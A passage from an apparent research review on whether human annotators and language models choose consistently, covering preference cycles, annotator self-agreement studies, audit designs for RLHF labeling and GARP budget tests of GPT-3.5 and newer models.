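It holds if we replace GARP with acyclicity, its counterpart for comparisons, and say that an annotator prefers whichever answer they pick more than half the time. Under Bradley–Terry, that is always the answer with the higher score, so these preferences can't form a cycle. But acyclic preferences need not fit Bradley–Terry, as the annotator with 70%, 70% and 75% shows, so Bradley–Terry is the stricter condition.

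The verdicts an auditor sees can form a cycle even when the annotator follows Bradley–Terry exactly. Suppose an annotator prefers A to B with probability 70%, B to C with probability 70% and A to C with probability 84.5%, and judges each pair once. The chance that they pick A over B, B over C and C over A is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.155, or about 7.6%. The opposite cycle is equally likely, so they produce a cycle about 15% of the time. If the three answers have equal scores, the figure rises to 25%. To reject Bradley–Terry, an auditor therefore has to show that the dataset contains more cycles than would be expected from the scores.

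Rawat cites Raheja and Pochhi (2026) for the claim, but their paper, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, describes the model's transitivity more loosely. They write that an annotator who prefers one answer to a second, and the second to a third, will prefer the first to the third "with high probability". That is true only when the score gaps are large. If the first two preferences each have a probability of 51%, the third has a probability of just 52%.

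### The evidence that people's preferences cycle

The best-known evidence of human preference cycles comes from the psychologist Amos Tversky, who in 1969 offered people pairs of gambles from a set of five. The gambles ranged from a 7/24 chance of winning $5 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4, in equal steps. Tversky expected some people to ignore the small difference in probability between neighboring gambles and pick the larger prize, but to notice the larger difference between the first and last gambles and pick the better chance. Such a person prefers each gamble to the next in the list, but the last to the first.

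After a pretest with 18 people, Tversky kept the eight who showed this pattern and had them choose from each of the ten pairs 20 times. He treated the gamble a person picked more often in a pair as the preferred one, and concluded that five of the eight significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity.

Regenwetter and colleagues argue that such a violation doesn't show that anyone's preferences are intransitive. They imagine a student who repeatedly offers an advisor a choice of two meeting places. The advisor always picks the place closer to that day's classroom, so every choice follows a consistent ranking, but the ranking changes with the classroom. Over many days, the advisor picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two-thirds of the time, and these majority choices form a cycle.

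They propose testing a mixture model, in which a person may have a different ranking on each occasion but never an intransitive one. This still restricts the probabilities. Whenever the person's ranking puts A above B and B above C, it must put A above C. Those occasions make up at least P(A, B) + P(B, C) − 1 of the total, so

P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) ≤ 1

For up to five options, inequalities of this form capture everything the mixture model implies about forced choices. The advisor passes, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Another advisor in the example picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 70%. These choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity but violate the mixture model, which, given the first two rates, requires A to beat C at least 80% of the time. As Song and colleagues note, passing either test doesn't guarantee passing the other.

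When Regenwetter and colleagues applied the mixture test to Tversky's data, six of the eight participants fell outside its limits, but only one by a statistically significant margin. They then repeated the experiment with 18 students who had not been pretested, using three sets of gambles and 20 repetitions of each pair. Of the 54 resulting datasets, 23 fit the mixture model perfectly and only two, both from the same student, violated it significantly.

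Their data also show why counting cycles can mislead. They grouped each student's first verdicts on all ten pairs into one batch, the second verdicts into another, and so on, then counted the circular triads in each batch. The two datasets that significantly violated the mixture model had 29 and 46 circular triads in total. Twelve of the other 52 datasets had more than 29, including six that fit the model perfectly. People who change their ranking between questions produce circular triads, as do people whose preferences really cycle.

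*Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reports a later Bayesian analysis by Daniel Cavagnaro and Clintin Davis-Stober, who co-wrote the 2011 paper. The analysis compared each transitive model with one that allowed any choice probabilities. For Tversky's eight participants, it found strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity in six cases and against the mixture model in three. In four replications of the experiment, similar analyses found strong evidence against the mixture model for about a quarter of the participants. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) graded Tversky's eight participants and Regenwetter's 18 instead of passing or failing them, and nine of the 26 received the top grade.

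Some people's preferences probably cycle when the options are designed to produce cycles, but a majority cycle in one person's choices is weak evidence that their preferences do. The cause of a cycle may matter less to a developer than to a psychologist. An annotator whose ranking changes from day to day may be rational, but a reward model that gives each answer one score still can't represent their choices.

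An annotator who answers by flipping a coin also passes all of these probability tests. If every probability is one half, the choices satisfy weak and strong stochastic transitivity, the mixture model, and Bradley–Terry with equal scores. Repeating the questions reveals that the answers are random, because the annotator agrees with their own earlier verdict only half the time.

### Consistent annotators with an inconsistent majority

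One person's choices can form a cycle if their ranking changes between comparisons, just as different rankings among the three annotators produced a cycle in the earlier example. Suppose the answers in that example were a brief, a thorough and a reassuring reply to someone worried about a headache.

| Comparison | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief or thorough | Brief | Thorough | Brief | Brief |
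| Thorough or reassuring | Thorough | Thorough | Reassuring | Thorough |
| Reassuring or brief | Brief | Reassuring | Reassuring | Reassuring |

Each annotator passes the consistency test with a coefficient of consistence of 1, but the majority's choices form a cycle, so the pooled dataset fails.

A Bradley–Terry model trained on these nine verdicts gives all three replies the same score, because each reply wins three of its six comparisons. It would also score them equally if the annotators had no preferences. Such cycles are not especially rare. If three annotators each picked one of the six possible rankings at random, their majority preference would cycle in one case in 18.

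The cycle can appear even if each annotator judges only one pair. Annotator 1 might compare the brief and thorough replies, annotator 2 the thorough and reassuring ones, and annotator 3 the reassuring and brief ones. Their three verdicts can form a cycle even though no annotator made a second choice that could contradict the first. Pooling can also hide inconsistency. If two annotators share a ranking, they outvote a third whose choices cycle, and the majority verdicts look consistent.

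Pooled comparisons may not show whether the annotators have preferences. If half of them rank three replies A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly, as it would if everyone flipped a coin. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that pairwise comparisons alone can't identify the mix of preferences in a varied group, and that identifying it requires rankings of three or more answers. An auditor can distinguish the two cases by giving each person all three pairs, since coin-flippers will produce cycles in a quarter of triads and annotators with fixed rankings will produce none.

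Rawat describes a 2024 proof by Ge and colleagues about reward models that score answers with a weighted sum of features. Standard Bradley–Terry training can make such a model rank one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the second, because the weights that best fit the other comparisons can get that pair wrong. Screening out inconsistent annotators would not fix this, because every annotator in the proof has a consistent ranking.

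### Training without a single score

Some training methods don't require each answer to have one score. Nash learning from human feedback, introduced by Munos and colleagues, treats training as a game between two language models, each rewarded for producing the answer that annotators would prefer. The goal is a model whose answers would win at least half the time, on average, against any other model's. In the headache example, the solution is to give each reply a third of the time, as in rock, paper, scissors. A Bradley–Terry reward model would score the replies equally, so training on those scores would not push the language model to change how often it gives each one.

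In *REBEL*, Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024) introduced a simpler training algorithm. It normally uses reward scores, but they say it can also be extended to intransitive preferences. Such methods let a developer train on majority cycles without first deciding whose ranking is right. These methods don't establish whether a cycle came from disagreement among people or from inattention, and a model trained on either would learn to vary its answers in the same way.

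## Auditing annotators before training a reward model

Nobody appears to have published a GARP test of the annotators who supply human feedback. Rawat's March 2026 survey covers several such tests of language models but none of annotators. Because annotators have no budgets and mostly judge unconnected pairs, an auditor has to either find records in which the same person happened to judge the same thing twice or assign judgments that could contradict each other.

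### Repeated ratings in two datasets

The closest published evidence comes from Ghafouri and colleagues, who searched two existing datasets for similar prompts scored by the same person. In PRISM, annotators score models' answers on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators score how harmful a prompt is, from 0 to 100. The researchers matched prompts using software that compares the meanings of sentences, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the person's two scores were at least 15 points apart.

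| Dataset | Similar pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Share | Median annotator's own share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 | 20% | 56% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 | 36% | 37% |

The PRISM result depends heavily on which pairs the researchers counted. In a robustness check with a wider pool but the same similarity threshold, 55% of the 43,933 similar pairs were inconsistent.

The strongest evidence is a set of 44 cases in which an annotator gave different scores to the same answer, from the same model, to the same prompt. The gaps ranged from 15 to 90 points. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases by their likely cause:

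| Likely cause | Cases | Average gap | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 36.5 | A friendly reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 33.1 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | 31.0 | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 22.0 | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

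Survey researchers have studied non-attitudes since at least 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to several political questions correlated only weakly with their earlier answers. A constructed preference is one that someone forms on the spot. For example, the annotator who scored the answer about Kanye West may have seen it as balanced one time and evasive the next. A measurement artifact comes from the task itself, for example when an annotator doesn't read the reply.

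These labels are educated guesses. The researchers couldn't see what the annotators were thinking, so they asked whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They decided that nobody could have one about a greeting, so their sorting method almost guaranteed that all 18 cases with generic content would be labeled non-attitudes. The 44 cases are all repeats with conflicting answers, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are.

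A change in score does not always mean a change in preference. Suppose an annotator scores two answers 60 and 40 one day, and 90 and 70 the next. Both scores rose by 30 points, but the annotator still prefers the same answer by the same margin. The person who scored a greeting 50 and then 100 may have first meant "nothing special" and later "nothing wrong". A developer who trains on comparisons would not notice such a shift.

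### Similar prompts are not always equivalent

All but one of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses. In the other 71, more than half of the total, the annotator was scoring different text and may have had a good reason to score it differently. Those pairs are therefore weak evidence of a problem with the annotators.

PluriHarms has a similar problem. Its 673 pairs of scores come from only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues considered only three of those equivalent. In the other four, they expected annotators to score one prompt as more harmful, for example because it described cruelty to a cat more graphically. On these four, 106 of the 392 pairs of scores differed by more than 15 points in the expected direction. The researchers treat these 106 as consistent in their detailed analysis but include them in the headline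 figure of 240.

The three equivalent pairs give a better estimate. On these, 29% of the paired scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. Two prompts about sabotaging a nuclear reactor produced the largest disagreement, with one annotator scoring them 100 and 0. The first prompt mentioned overriding control systems and ignoring alarms, while the second mentioned maximizing power output and suppressing automatic shutdown. The average score was 15 points lower for the second wording. Annotators may have reacted to superficial wording or thought the second request sounded less like sabotage. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, so it would be useful to ask other people whether they agree.

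### Strict raters can look consistent

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistent annotators judge harm differently from consistent ones. For this they used another measure, which doesn't require any repeats. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each annotator and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's scores within the theme / average variance of the same number of their scores picked at random

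A ratio near 1 means an annotator's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Annotators with below-median ratios scored prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than those with above-median ratios. The correlation between an annotator's ratio and average harm score was −0.65.

One possible explanation is that people who score everything near 100 have little room to be inconsistent. The formula corrects for the simplest form of this problem. If someone scores every prompt between 90 and 100, their scores vary little within a theme, but randomly picked scores also vary little, so the ratio need not be low.

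Strictness can still lower the ratio in another way. Suppose ten prompts are numbered 1 to 10 in order of increasing severity, and prompts 6 to 10 are about weapons. A strict annotator scores prompts 6 to 10 at 100 and the rest at 0. A lenient one scores only prompts 9 and 10 at 100 and the rest at 0. The strict annotator's weapons scores are all 100, so the ratio is 0. The lenient annotator's weapons scores are 0, 0, 0, 100 and 100, which vary more than the same annotator's scores across all ten prompts, so the ratio is above 1. The ratios differ, but both annotators follow a fixed rule and would give the same scores again.

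The 13-point gap could therefore come partly or entirely from how the ratio works, so it doesn't establish that careless people are more permissive. Comparing harm scores with the same annotators' agreement on identical repeats would show whether they are.

This also affects the study's most striking result, that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm verdict for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers simulated panels of five annotators, with a score of 50 as the cutoff for harmful. Compared with panels drawn from all annotators, panels from the more consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half flipped it on 11. Seventeen would be 18.6% of about 91 prompts, and all 28 would be 18.6% of about 150, so the 18.6% may include flips from keeping only the less consistent annotators. Discarding any half of the annotators could also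 flip some close verdicts, so a fair comparison would include panels from a randomly chosen half.

### How often people agree with themselves

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) deliberately had some participants judge the same pairs of answers twice. The answers responded to questions the participants had previously asked ChatGPT, and only one answer in each pair drew on the participant's personal information. Ten people returned after three days and judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases, or 68%.

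Agreement was 74% when people had originally found one answer much better, and 59% when they had found it slightly better. The researchers concluded that slight preferences were too unreliable and tested their model on only the strong ones, which made up 291 of the 673 preferences. The evidence for discarding so many is weak, because the 59% comes from 29 pairs and the gap could easily be due to chance. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the changes may have been from a slight preference to none.

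In a much larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session contained 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed every attention check, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated question about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question. Answers were least stable when each patient had several advantages over the other. An earlier study with fewer participants, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), repeated kidney questions in ten sessions over two weeks.

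The two studies measured different things, so the kidney results are not as much better than the 68% agreement on chatbot answers as they look. If someone departs from their usual answer 20% of the time, any two of their answers will differ 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time, the same disagreement rate as for the chatbot answers. A 6% departure rate corresponds to about 11% disagreement.

People can be more consistent on other kinds of questions. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had annotators rate how similar two model responses were on a five-point scale. When they saw some pairs again later, in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. Someone picking ratings at random would come that close 52% of the time, but would be very unlikely to do so every time. The annotators agreed much less with each other. Their agreement on similarity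 of meaning was 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Knowing how often people agree with themselves helps to interpret disagreement between them. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports that pairs of experts agreed on 71.4% of comparisons between research reports, and treats this as a practical upper limit on how well a model can predict the experts' verdicts. A model could exceed that limit if the experts all share the same preferences and each independently makes a mistake about 17% of the time. Two experts would then agree about 71% of the time, while a perfect model would match each expert about 83% of the time. If the experts instead have stable but different preferences, the disagreement is about values or taste. Asking each expert some of the questions twice would help to distinguish these cases.

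Annotators may also fail to notice when someone changes their answer. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between two AI responses and then justify their choice. On four trials per person, the justification page showed the rejected response as the one they had selected. Participants missed 91% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. Many then praised a response they had just rejected. Asking annotators to explain their verdicts is therefore a poor way to check them. The missed swaps don't prove that the original choices were arbitrary, though, because a person can have a good reason for a choice and forget it a moment later.

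### Repeats find careless annotators sooner than triads

A developer who designs the labeling job can check an annotator's consistency by having them judge the same pair of answers twice, or judge all three pairs in a triad of answers. To compare these checks, suppose the annotator has a true ranking but picks the lower-ranked answer with probability e in each comparison, independently of the others.

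A repeated pair disagrees if the annotator makes a mistake on exactly one of the two occasions. The probability is

e(1 − e) + (1 − e)e = 2e(1 − e)

For a triad, let the true ranking be A, B, C. One possible cycle has A over B, B over C and C over A, which requires a mistake only on the last pair. The opposite cycle requires mistakes on the other two pairs. The probability of a cycle is therefore

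(1 − e)²e + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e)

This is half the rate for repeated pairs, and a triad also takes three labels where a repeated pair takes two. With 60 labels, an auditor can check 20 triads or 30 repeated pairs:

| Error rate e | Triad cycles | Repeated pair disagrees | Expected cycles in 20 triads | Expected disagreements in 30 repeated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 18% | 1.8 | 5.4 |
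| 0.25 | 18.75% | 37.5% | 3.75 | 11.25 |
| 0.5 (coin flips) | 25% | 50% | 5 | 15 |

Repeated pairs produce three times as many failures per label as triads. Suppose the auditor flags anyone with at least 10 disagreements in 30 repeated pairs, or at least 5 cycles in 20 triads. Either rule wrongly flags about 3% of annotators with an error rate of 0.1. Repeated pairs catch 98% of annotators who answer at random, compared with 59% for triads. For annotators with an error rate of 0.25, the rates are 74% and 32%.

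Real triads may reveal even fewer mistakes, because people rarely confuse the best answer with the worst. If an annotator misorders neighboring answers a quarter of the time but never misorders the best and worst, the chance of a cycle falls from 18.75% to 6.25%.

Triads do add more to the training data than repeats, because their labels all compare different pairs. They can also detect annotators whose preferences really cycle. For example, an annotator who chooses the more accurate answer when the difference in accuracy is obvious, and the shorter answer otherwise, could give the same verdict on every repeated pair and still produce a cycle.

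Repeating a pair reveals position bias only if the auditor reverses the order of the answers. An annotator who always picks the answer on the left will agree with themselves every time if the order stays the same, and never if it is reversed. In triads with random ordering, this annotator produces cycles 25% of the time, the same rate as someone flipping a coin. Reversed repeats therefore identify position bias much more clearly than triads do.

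An annotator who always picks the longer answer passes both checks. To catch this, the auditor needs some pairs in which the longer answer is clearly worse, and someone has to decide in advance which answer is right.

### How to run the audit

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that people are less likely to remember their earlier verdict. In their example, 500 repeats at $0.50 each add $250 to a $5,000 labeling budget. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. Under the error model above, 15 repeats with a cutoff of 6 disagreements would catch 85% of annotators who choose at random but only about half of those with an error rate of 0.25. Thirty repeats would be a better minimum for judging individuals.

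A reasonable audit would show each annotator 30 randomly chosen pairs again in a later session, with the two answers in reverse order. It would also include a few triads and some pairs with a known correct answer. The pairs should include both easy and difficult comparisons, because annotators who contradict themselves only on close calls are very different from those who do so on obvious ones. Annotators could also have a "no preference" button, though some might overuse it to save effort.

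The auditor can estimate an annotator's error rate from the share d of repeated pairs that disagree:

e = (1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2

The 32% disagreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* implies an average error rate of 0.2, with lower rates on easy pairs than on hard ones. Annotators can therefore be compared fairly only if they label similar mixtures of easy and hard pairs.

For more important datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend rewording 10% to 15% of the items to test whether annotators react to superficial differences. Their most thorough audit, which increases labeling costs by at least half, repeats 20% to 30% of items after one or two weeks and adds interviews with 10 to 20 annotators about how they interpret the instructions. The interviews can reveal differences in what annotators mean by "helpful" that repeated items miss.

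### A proposal for a budget task

To use GARP itself, an auditor would have to give annotators budgets. The following design is a proposal, which nobody appears to have tried.

Suppose annotators have 12 tokens to spend on the contents of a reply to someone with back pain. In one round, each explanation of a possible cause costs 1 token and each practical step costs 2. In another round, the prices swap. An annotator who buys 2 explanations and 5 steps in the first round, then 5 explanations and 2 steps in the second, has violated GARP. Each reply would have cost only 9 tokens in the round when the annotator chose the other one, so the CCEI is 9/12, or 0.75.

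A full test might have 25 rounds with randomly drawn prices, like the Dutch investment experiment, which random choosers almost never passed. Several details would matter:

- The annotator must want more of both things, so the budgets should be too small to buy an overlong reply.
- The tokens should buy words of explanation and words of advice, because whole causes and steps could leave unspent tokens and cause false violations.
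- The person asking should stay the same in every round, just as Andrews recommends fixing a language model's role. An annotator may reasonably want different replies for a nurse and a frightened teenager.
- The choices should have consequences. The developer could pick one round at random and use the annotator's choice to write a reply to a real user.

Such a task would measure the size of an annotator's contradictions as well as their number. It would also show how the annotator trades explanation against advice, which a single comparison can't reveal. But annotators would be choosing amounts of explanation and advice, and they may not like the reply that results. Earlier experiments found that CCEI scores are only moderately reliable and carry over poorly from one setting to another. A first trial should therefore give the same annotators both the budget task and 30 repeated comparisons,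 to find out whether one predicts the other. If it doesn't, the repeated comparisons are the better audit, because they test the judgments that the developer will use.

### Dropping, weighting and modeling

The simplest response to a failed audit is to drop the annotator or the unreliable labels. Without an audit, developers may not notice unreliable labels, because a reward model's accuracy can stay high despite them. Wu randomly swapped the preferred and rejected answers in some of the training data, then trained reward models of two sizes. Swapping 10% of the labels reduced the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The smaller model's average score gap between preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong, and the larger model's halved at about 33%.

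A smaller gap can be harmless. If people prefer one answer to another 90% of the time, the Bradley–Terry gap is 2.2. Randomly swapping 16% of the labels reduces the apparent preference to 77% and the gap to 1.2, but the same answer still scores higher. The damage was clearer when Wu used the reward models to pick the best of 64 answers. With half the labels swapped, a reward model trained on clean data scored the picks no higher than random ones, but the corrupted model's own scores for its picks kept rising as it chose from more answers.

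In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) compared dropping labels with a more elaborate method, in which they estimated each annotator's reliability from how well their verdicts matched an inferred consensus. They used these estimates to choose the most likely preference for each pair, discarded likely ties, and gave more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agreed. The table shows how often models trained on the resulting data beat reference answers on two benchmarks. All the models started from Llama 3 8B, and the second column corrects for the advantage of longer answers.

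| Training data | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary majority labels | 39.5% | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Without the least confident labels | 38.7% | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Full reliability method | 40.7% | 38.3% | 46.6% |
| Reliability method without weighting | 40.1% | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Weighting without reliability estimates | 39.0% | 35.8% | 42.5% |

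Most of the gain came from choosing the labels more carefully, and weighting added a little. The method also discarded more pairs as ties (29% compared with 12%), which may explain part of the improvement. Results for other training algorithms ranged from large gains to slight losses.

These experiments trained language models directly, without a separate reward model. Their reliability score measures agreement with other annotators rather than consistency, so someone with unusual but perfectly stable preferences gets a low score. Most annotators with the lowest scores had labeled too few pairs for a good estimate. Weighting annotators by their consistency on repeated pairs would be fairer, since it compares each person only with themselves.

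A developer can also keep all the labels and include each annotator's error rate in the statistical model. If several annotators judge the same pair and make independent mistakes, the best way to combine their verdicts gives each person the weight

ln((1 − e) / e)

This weight is 2.2 for an error rate of 0.1, 1.1 for 0.25 and 0 for 0.5. Two annotators with an error rate of 0.25 exactly balance one with an error rate of 0.1. Annotators who choose at random have no influence, so nobody has to choose a cutoff for dropping people.

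The weakness of this approach is that it treats all inconsistency as random error around a true preference. Ghafouri and colleagues object that a person with no opinion, a person swayed by wording and a person who misread the task need different treatment. Extra parameters can describe these differences only if the data include checks that distinguish them. For example, an annotator who is always frightened by the word "alarms" may give the same answer each time an identical question is repeated, so the repeats would not reveal the effect of the wording.

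### Rewriting the task

If many annotators contradict themselves on the same items, the items are more likely to be the cause than the people are. In PluriHarms, the inconsistency ratio varied more than four times as much between themes as between annotators, though part of this may reflect how varied the prompts in each theme were. Demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer can't avoid the problem by hiring a particular kind of person.

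Ghafouri and colleagues recommend removing greetings and other content that gives people no basis for a preference. They also suggest replacing a broad question about quality with separate ones about accuracy, completeness and clarity. If annotators must give an overall verdict, the instructions can specify which criterion should take priority.

A developer can test such changes by randomly giving annotators the old or new instructions and comparing the two groups' agreement on repeated pairs. Better agreement doesn't prove that the task is better, however. If the developer tells annotators to prefer the shorter answer, they will become very consistent, but their choices will reveal the developer's preference. Clearer instructions are most useful when the developer already knows what to measure, such as factual accuracy, and riskier when the purpose is to find out what people value.

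### Filtering changes whose values count

Giving some annotators less influence can change the values in the data. In PluriHarms, keeping only the annotators with low inconsistency ratios would make the average harm judgment stricter. If strictness itself lowers the ratio, the filter would select people for their views while appearing to select them for quality. Down-weighting annotators with high ratios would have the same effect on a smaller scale.

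A filter based on true repeats would avoid that problem, but it could still favor some ways of thinking. Keswani and colleagues found that people gave less stable answers when they considered more features of the patients, and somewhat less stable ones when they took longer to decide. Someone who always gives the kidney to the patient with more children would pass easily, while someone who struggles to balance waiting time, life expectancy and the risk of rejection might fail. Removing the second person would make the data more consistent by discarding careful answers to a hard question.

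People may also change their minds for good reasons. Participants with stable answers tended to rely more on their most important feature as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues suggest that they might have been clarifying their views or just getting tired. A developer should keep the later preferences if people were clarifying their views and the earlier ones if they were tired, but can't tell which from the choices alone. It would help to ask people who reverse a verdict which answer they now endorse, although Wu's results are a reason not to rely entirely on their explanations.

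At a minimum, a developer should compare the average judgments and the mix of annotators before and after filtering. Filtering that mainly removes contradictory judgments on obvious questions is probably removing careless answers. If it shifts the average judgment on contested questions, the developer is also choosing between values and should justify that choice separately.

Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still an open question whether any of this produces better reward models. Keswani and colleagues found that models' error rates were 5 to 16 percentage points higher when predicting the choices of the least stable people than those of the most stable. But some of that error is unavoidable, since no model can perfectly predict someone who answers the same question differently each time. In *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, Shen, Chen and colleagues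 (2023) found that more consistent reward models led to more useful chatbots. They improved consistency by altering the wording of training examples and averaging scores across similar ones, rather than by selecting annotators.

Researchers could test the audit directly by training three reward models on the same number of labels. The first would use labels from annotators who passed the audit, the second labels from a random selection of annotators, and the third labels from all annotators, with estimated error rates. The researchers would then compare how well the models predict new verdicts from all the annotators, including those who failed. Testing only on annotators who passed would give the first model an unfair advantage and hide any loss of accuracy for those who failed.

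## Budget tests of language models

A GARP test assumes that a single chooser made all the choices. Anyone testing a language model must therefore first decide what counts as one chooser, and that decision can change the result.

### What counts as one chooser

An experimenter can ask each budget question in a new conversation or ask them all in one conversation, where the model can see its earlier choices. Suppose a model has no preference between two goods, picks an arbitrary 60–40 split of the money in its first answer, and copies that split for every later budget. Its choices satisfy GARP, because always spending 60% on one good maximizes a well-behaved utility function. If the experimenter starts a new conversation for each budget, the same model picks a new split each time and scores like a random chooser.

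When a model answers all the questions in a single conversation, it can see its earlier choices, much as people in a laboratory experiment can remember theirs. The model could therefore pass the test by drawing on the transcript. Asking each question in a fresh conversation removes that possibility, so a pass has to come from the model and the wording of the question. This is also closer to how a model serves many users who never see each other's chats.

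Every run uses the same trained network, so repeating the test 100 times doesn't produce 100 choosers, as testing 100 people would. Personas raise a similar problem, which is why Andrews recommends testing each role separately.

### GPT-3.5 and the first budget test

Chen and colleagues ran the founding study in 2023 on GPT-3.5, which OpenAI has long since replaced. They told the model to act as a human decision maker and gave it 100 points to divide between two accounts. In a typical question, each point in account A returned $0.80 and each point in account B returned $0.20. One run had 25 such questions with random returns, sent without a break. The researchers did 100 runs in each of four domains:

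- risk, where only one of the two accounts would pay out, with equal chances;
- time, where one account paid today and the other in a month;
- sharing, where one account paid the decision maker and the other a stranger;
- food, where the points bought meat and tomatoes.

They also gave the tasks to 347 Americans, divided among the standard version and two variations. The table shows mean CCEIs. The human scores are from the standard version only.

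| Domain | People | GPT-3.5, standard | GPT-3.5, prices reversed | GPT-3.5, 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Sharing | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

In the standard version, 81% to 95% of the 100 runs in each domain had no violations, compared with 44% to 79% of the people. The test was hard to pass by chance, since 99.9% of simulated random choosers failed it, with an average CCEI of about 0.72.

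The 100 GPT-3.5 runs behaved much more like one chooser than like 100. As a check, the researchers built synthetic choosers by randomly drawing 25 choices from either different people or different GPT-3.5 runs. At least 95% of the synthetic choosers built from people's choices violated GARP, compared with only 8% to 26% of those built from GPT-3.5's. The model's consistency therefore didn't depend on copying its own answers within a run. But the comparison with people is uneven, because it compares many people with one model measured many times.

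### The same budgets in different words

The high scores depended on how the question stated the prices. In the reversed version, the model read that every 1.25 points in account A returned $1 and every 5 points in account B returned $1. This is the same budget as before, since 1/1.25 is 0.8 and 1/5 is 0.2. A chooser who cares only about the money should choose the same amounts.

In sample answers to one practice question, GPT-3.5 divided its points differently when the wording was reversed. Account A paid today and account B paid in a month. Under the standard wording, the model put 75 points into account A, for $60 today and $5 in a month. Under the reversed wording, it put only 40 points into account A, for $32 today and $12 in a month.

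Across the full test, the reversed wording lowered the mean CCEI in every domain, and in the sharing task the mean fell slightly below the random choosers' average. The model also largely stopped responding to prices. In the standard version, the correlation between the relative price of the two goods and the relative amounts the model bought was between −0.95 and −0.99, so it reliably bought less of the more expensive good. With the reversed wording, the correlation ranged from −0.50 to +0.27. People's consistency also fell, but by less than the model's.

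The other variation replaced free allocation with a list of 11 options from the same budget line. Some loss of consistency is unavoidable because a chooser's favorite allocation may not be on the list, but the loss should be tiny. For a chooser with the preferences that fit GPT-3.5's standard answers, choosing the best of the 11 options wastes at most about 0.5% of the budget, so the CCEI should stay above 0.99. The model's scores instead fell to between 0.780 and 0.908.

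Chen and colleagues conjecture that the model relies on common phrases when a task looks unfamiliar. Writing about dividing money often uses "50-50 split", so unusual price wording would shift the model's choices toward the midpoint. With a list of options, the model would tend to choose the first or last item because "all or nothing" is common in writing about options. The model did choose the ends of the budget line much more often when it saw a list.

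This can only be part of the explanation, because a model that followed either habit every time would pass the test. The contradictions must come from switching between habits, or between the two ends of the list, without regard to prices. Suppose a model puts everything into account A when A returns $0.50 a point and B returns $1, then puts everything into B when the returns swap. It gets $50 each time instead of $100, and its CCEI is 0.5.

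### Newer models and the format of the conversation

In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) repeated the risk and sharing tasks with four later models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were large general-purpose models, while Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B were small enough to run on a good home computer. In the baseline version, the researchers asked one question at a time and kept the earlier questions and answers in view. In one variation they put all 25 questions in a single prompt, and in another they kept the questions separate but offered 21 options for each. Each table cell gives the mean CCEI for risk and then for sharing.

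| Model | Baseline | All 25 at once | 21 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000, 0.994 | 0.999, 1.000 | 1.000, 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000, 0.999 | 1.000, 1.000 | 1.000, 0.994 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.953, 0.968 | 0.841, 0.756 | 0.853, 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.980, 0.994 | 0.739, 0.889 | 0.902, 0.916 |

The larger models were almost perfectly consistent in every format. In the baseline, the smaller ones were about as consistent as people, but Qwen's score on the risk task fell to 0.739 when it had to answer everything at once, close to the score of random choosers on similar budgets. Qwen also became less consistent when the researchers raised the hypothetical stakes, although higher stakes should not make a utility maximizer's choices inconsistent.

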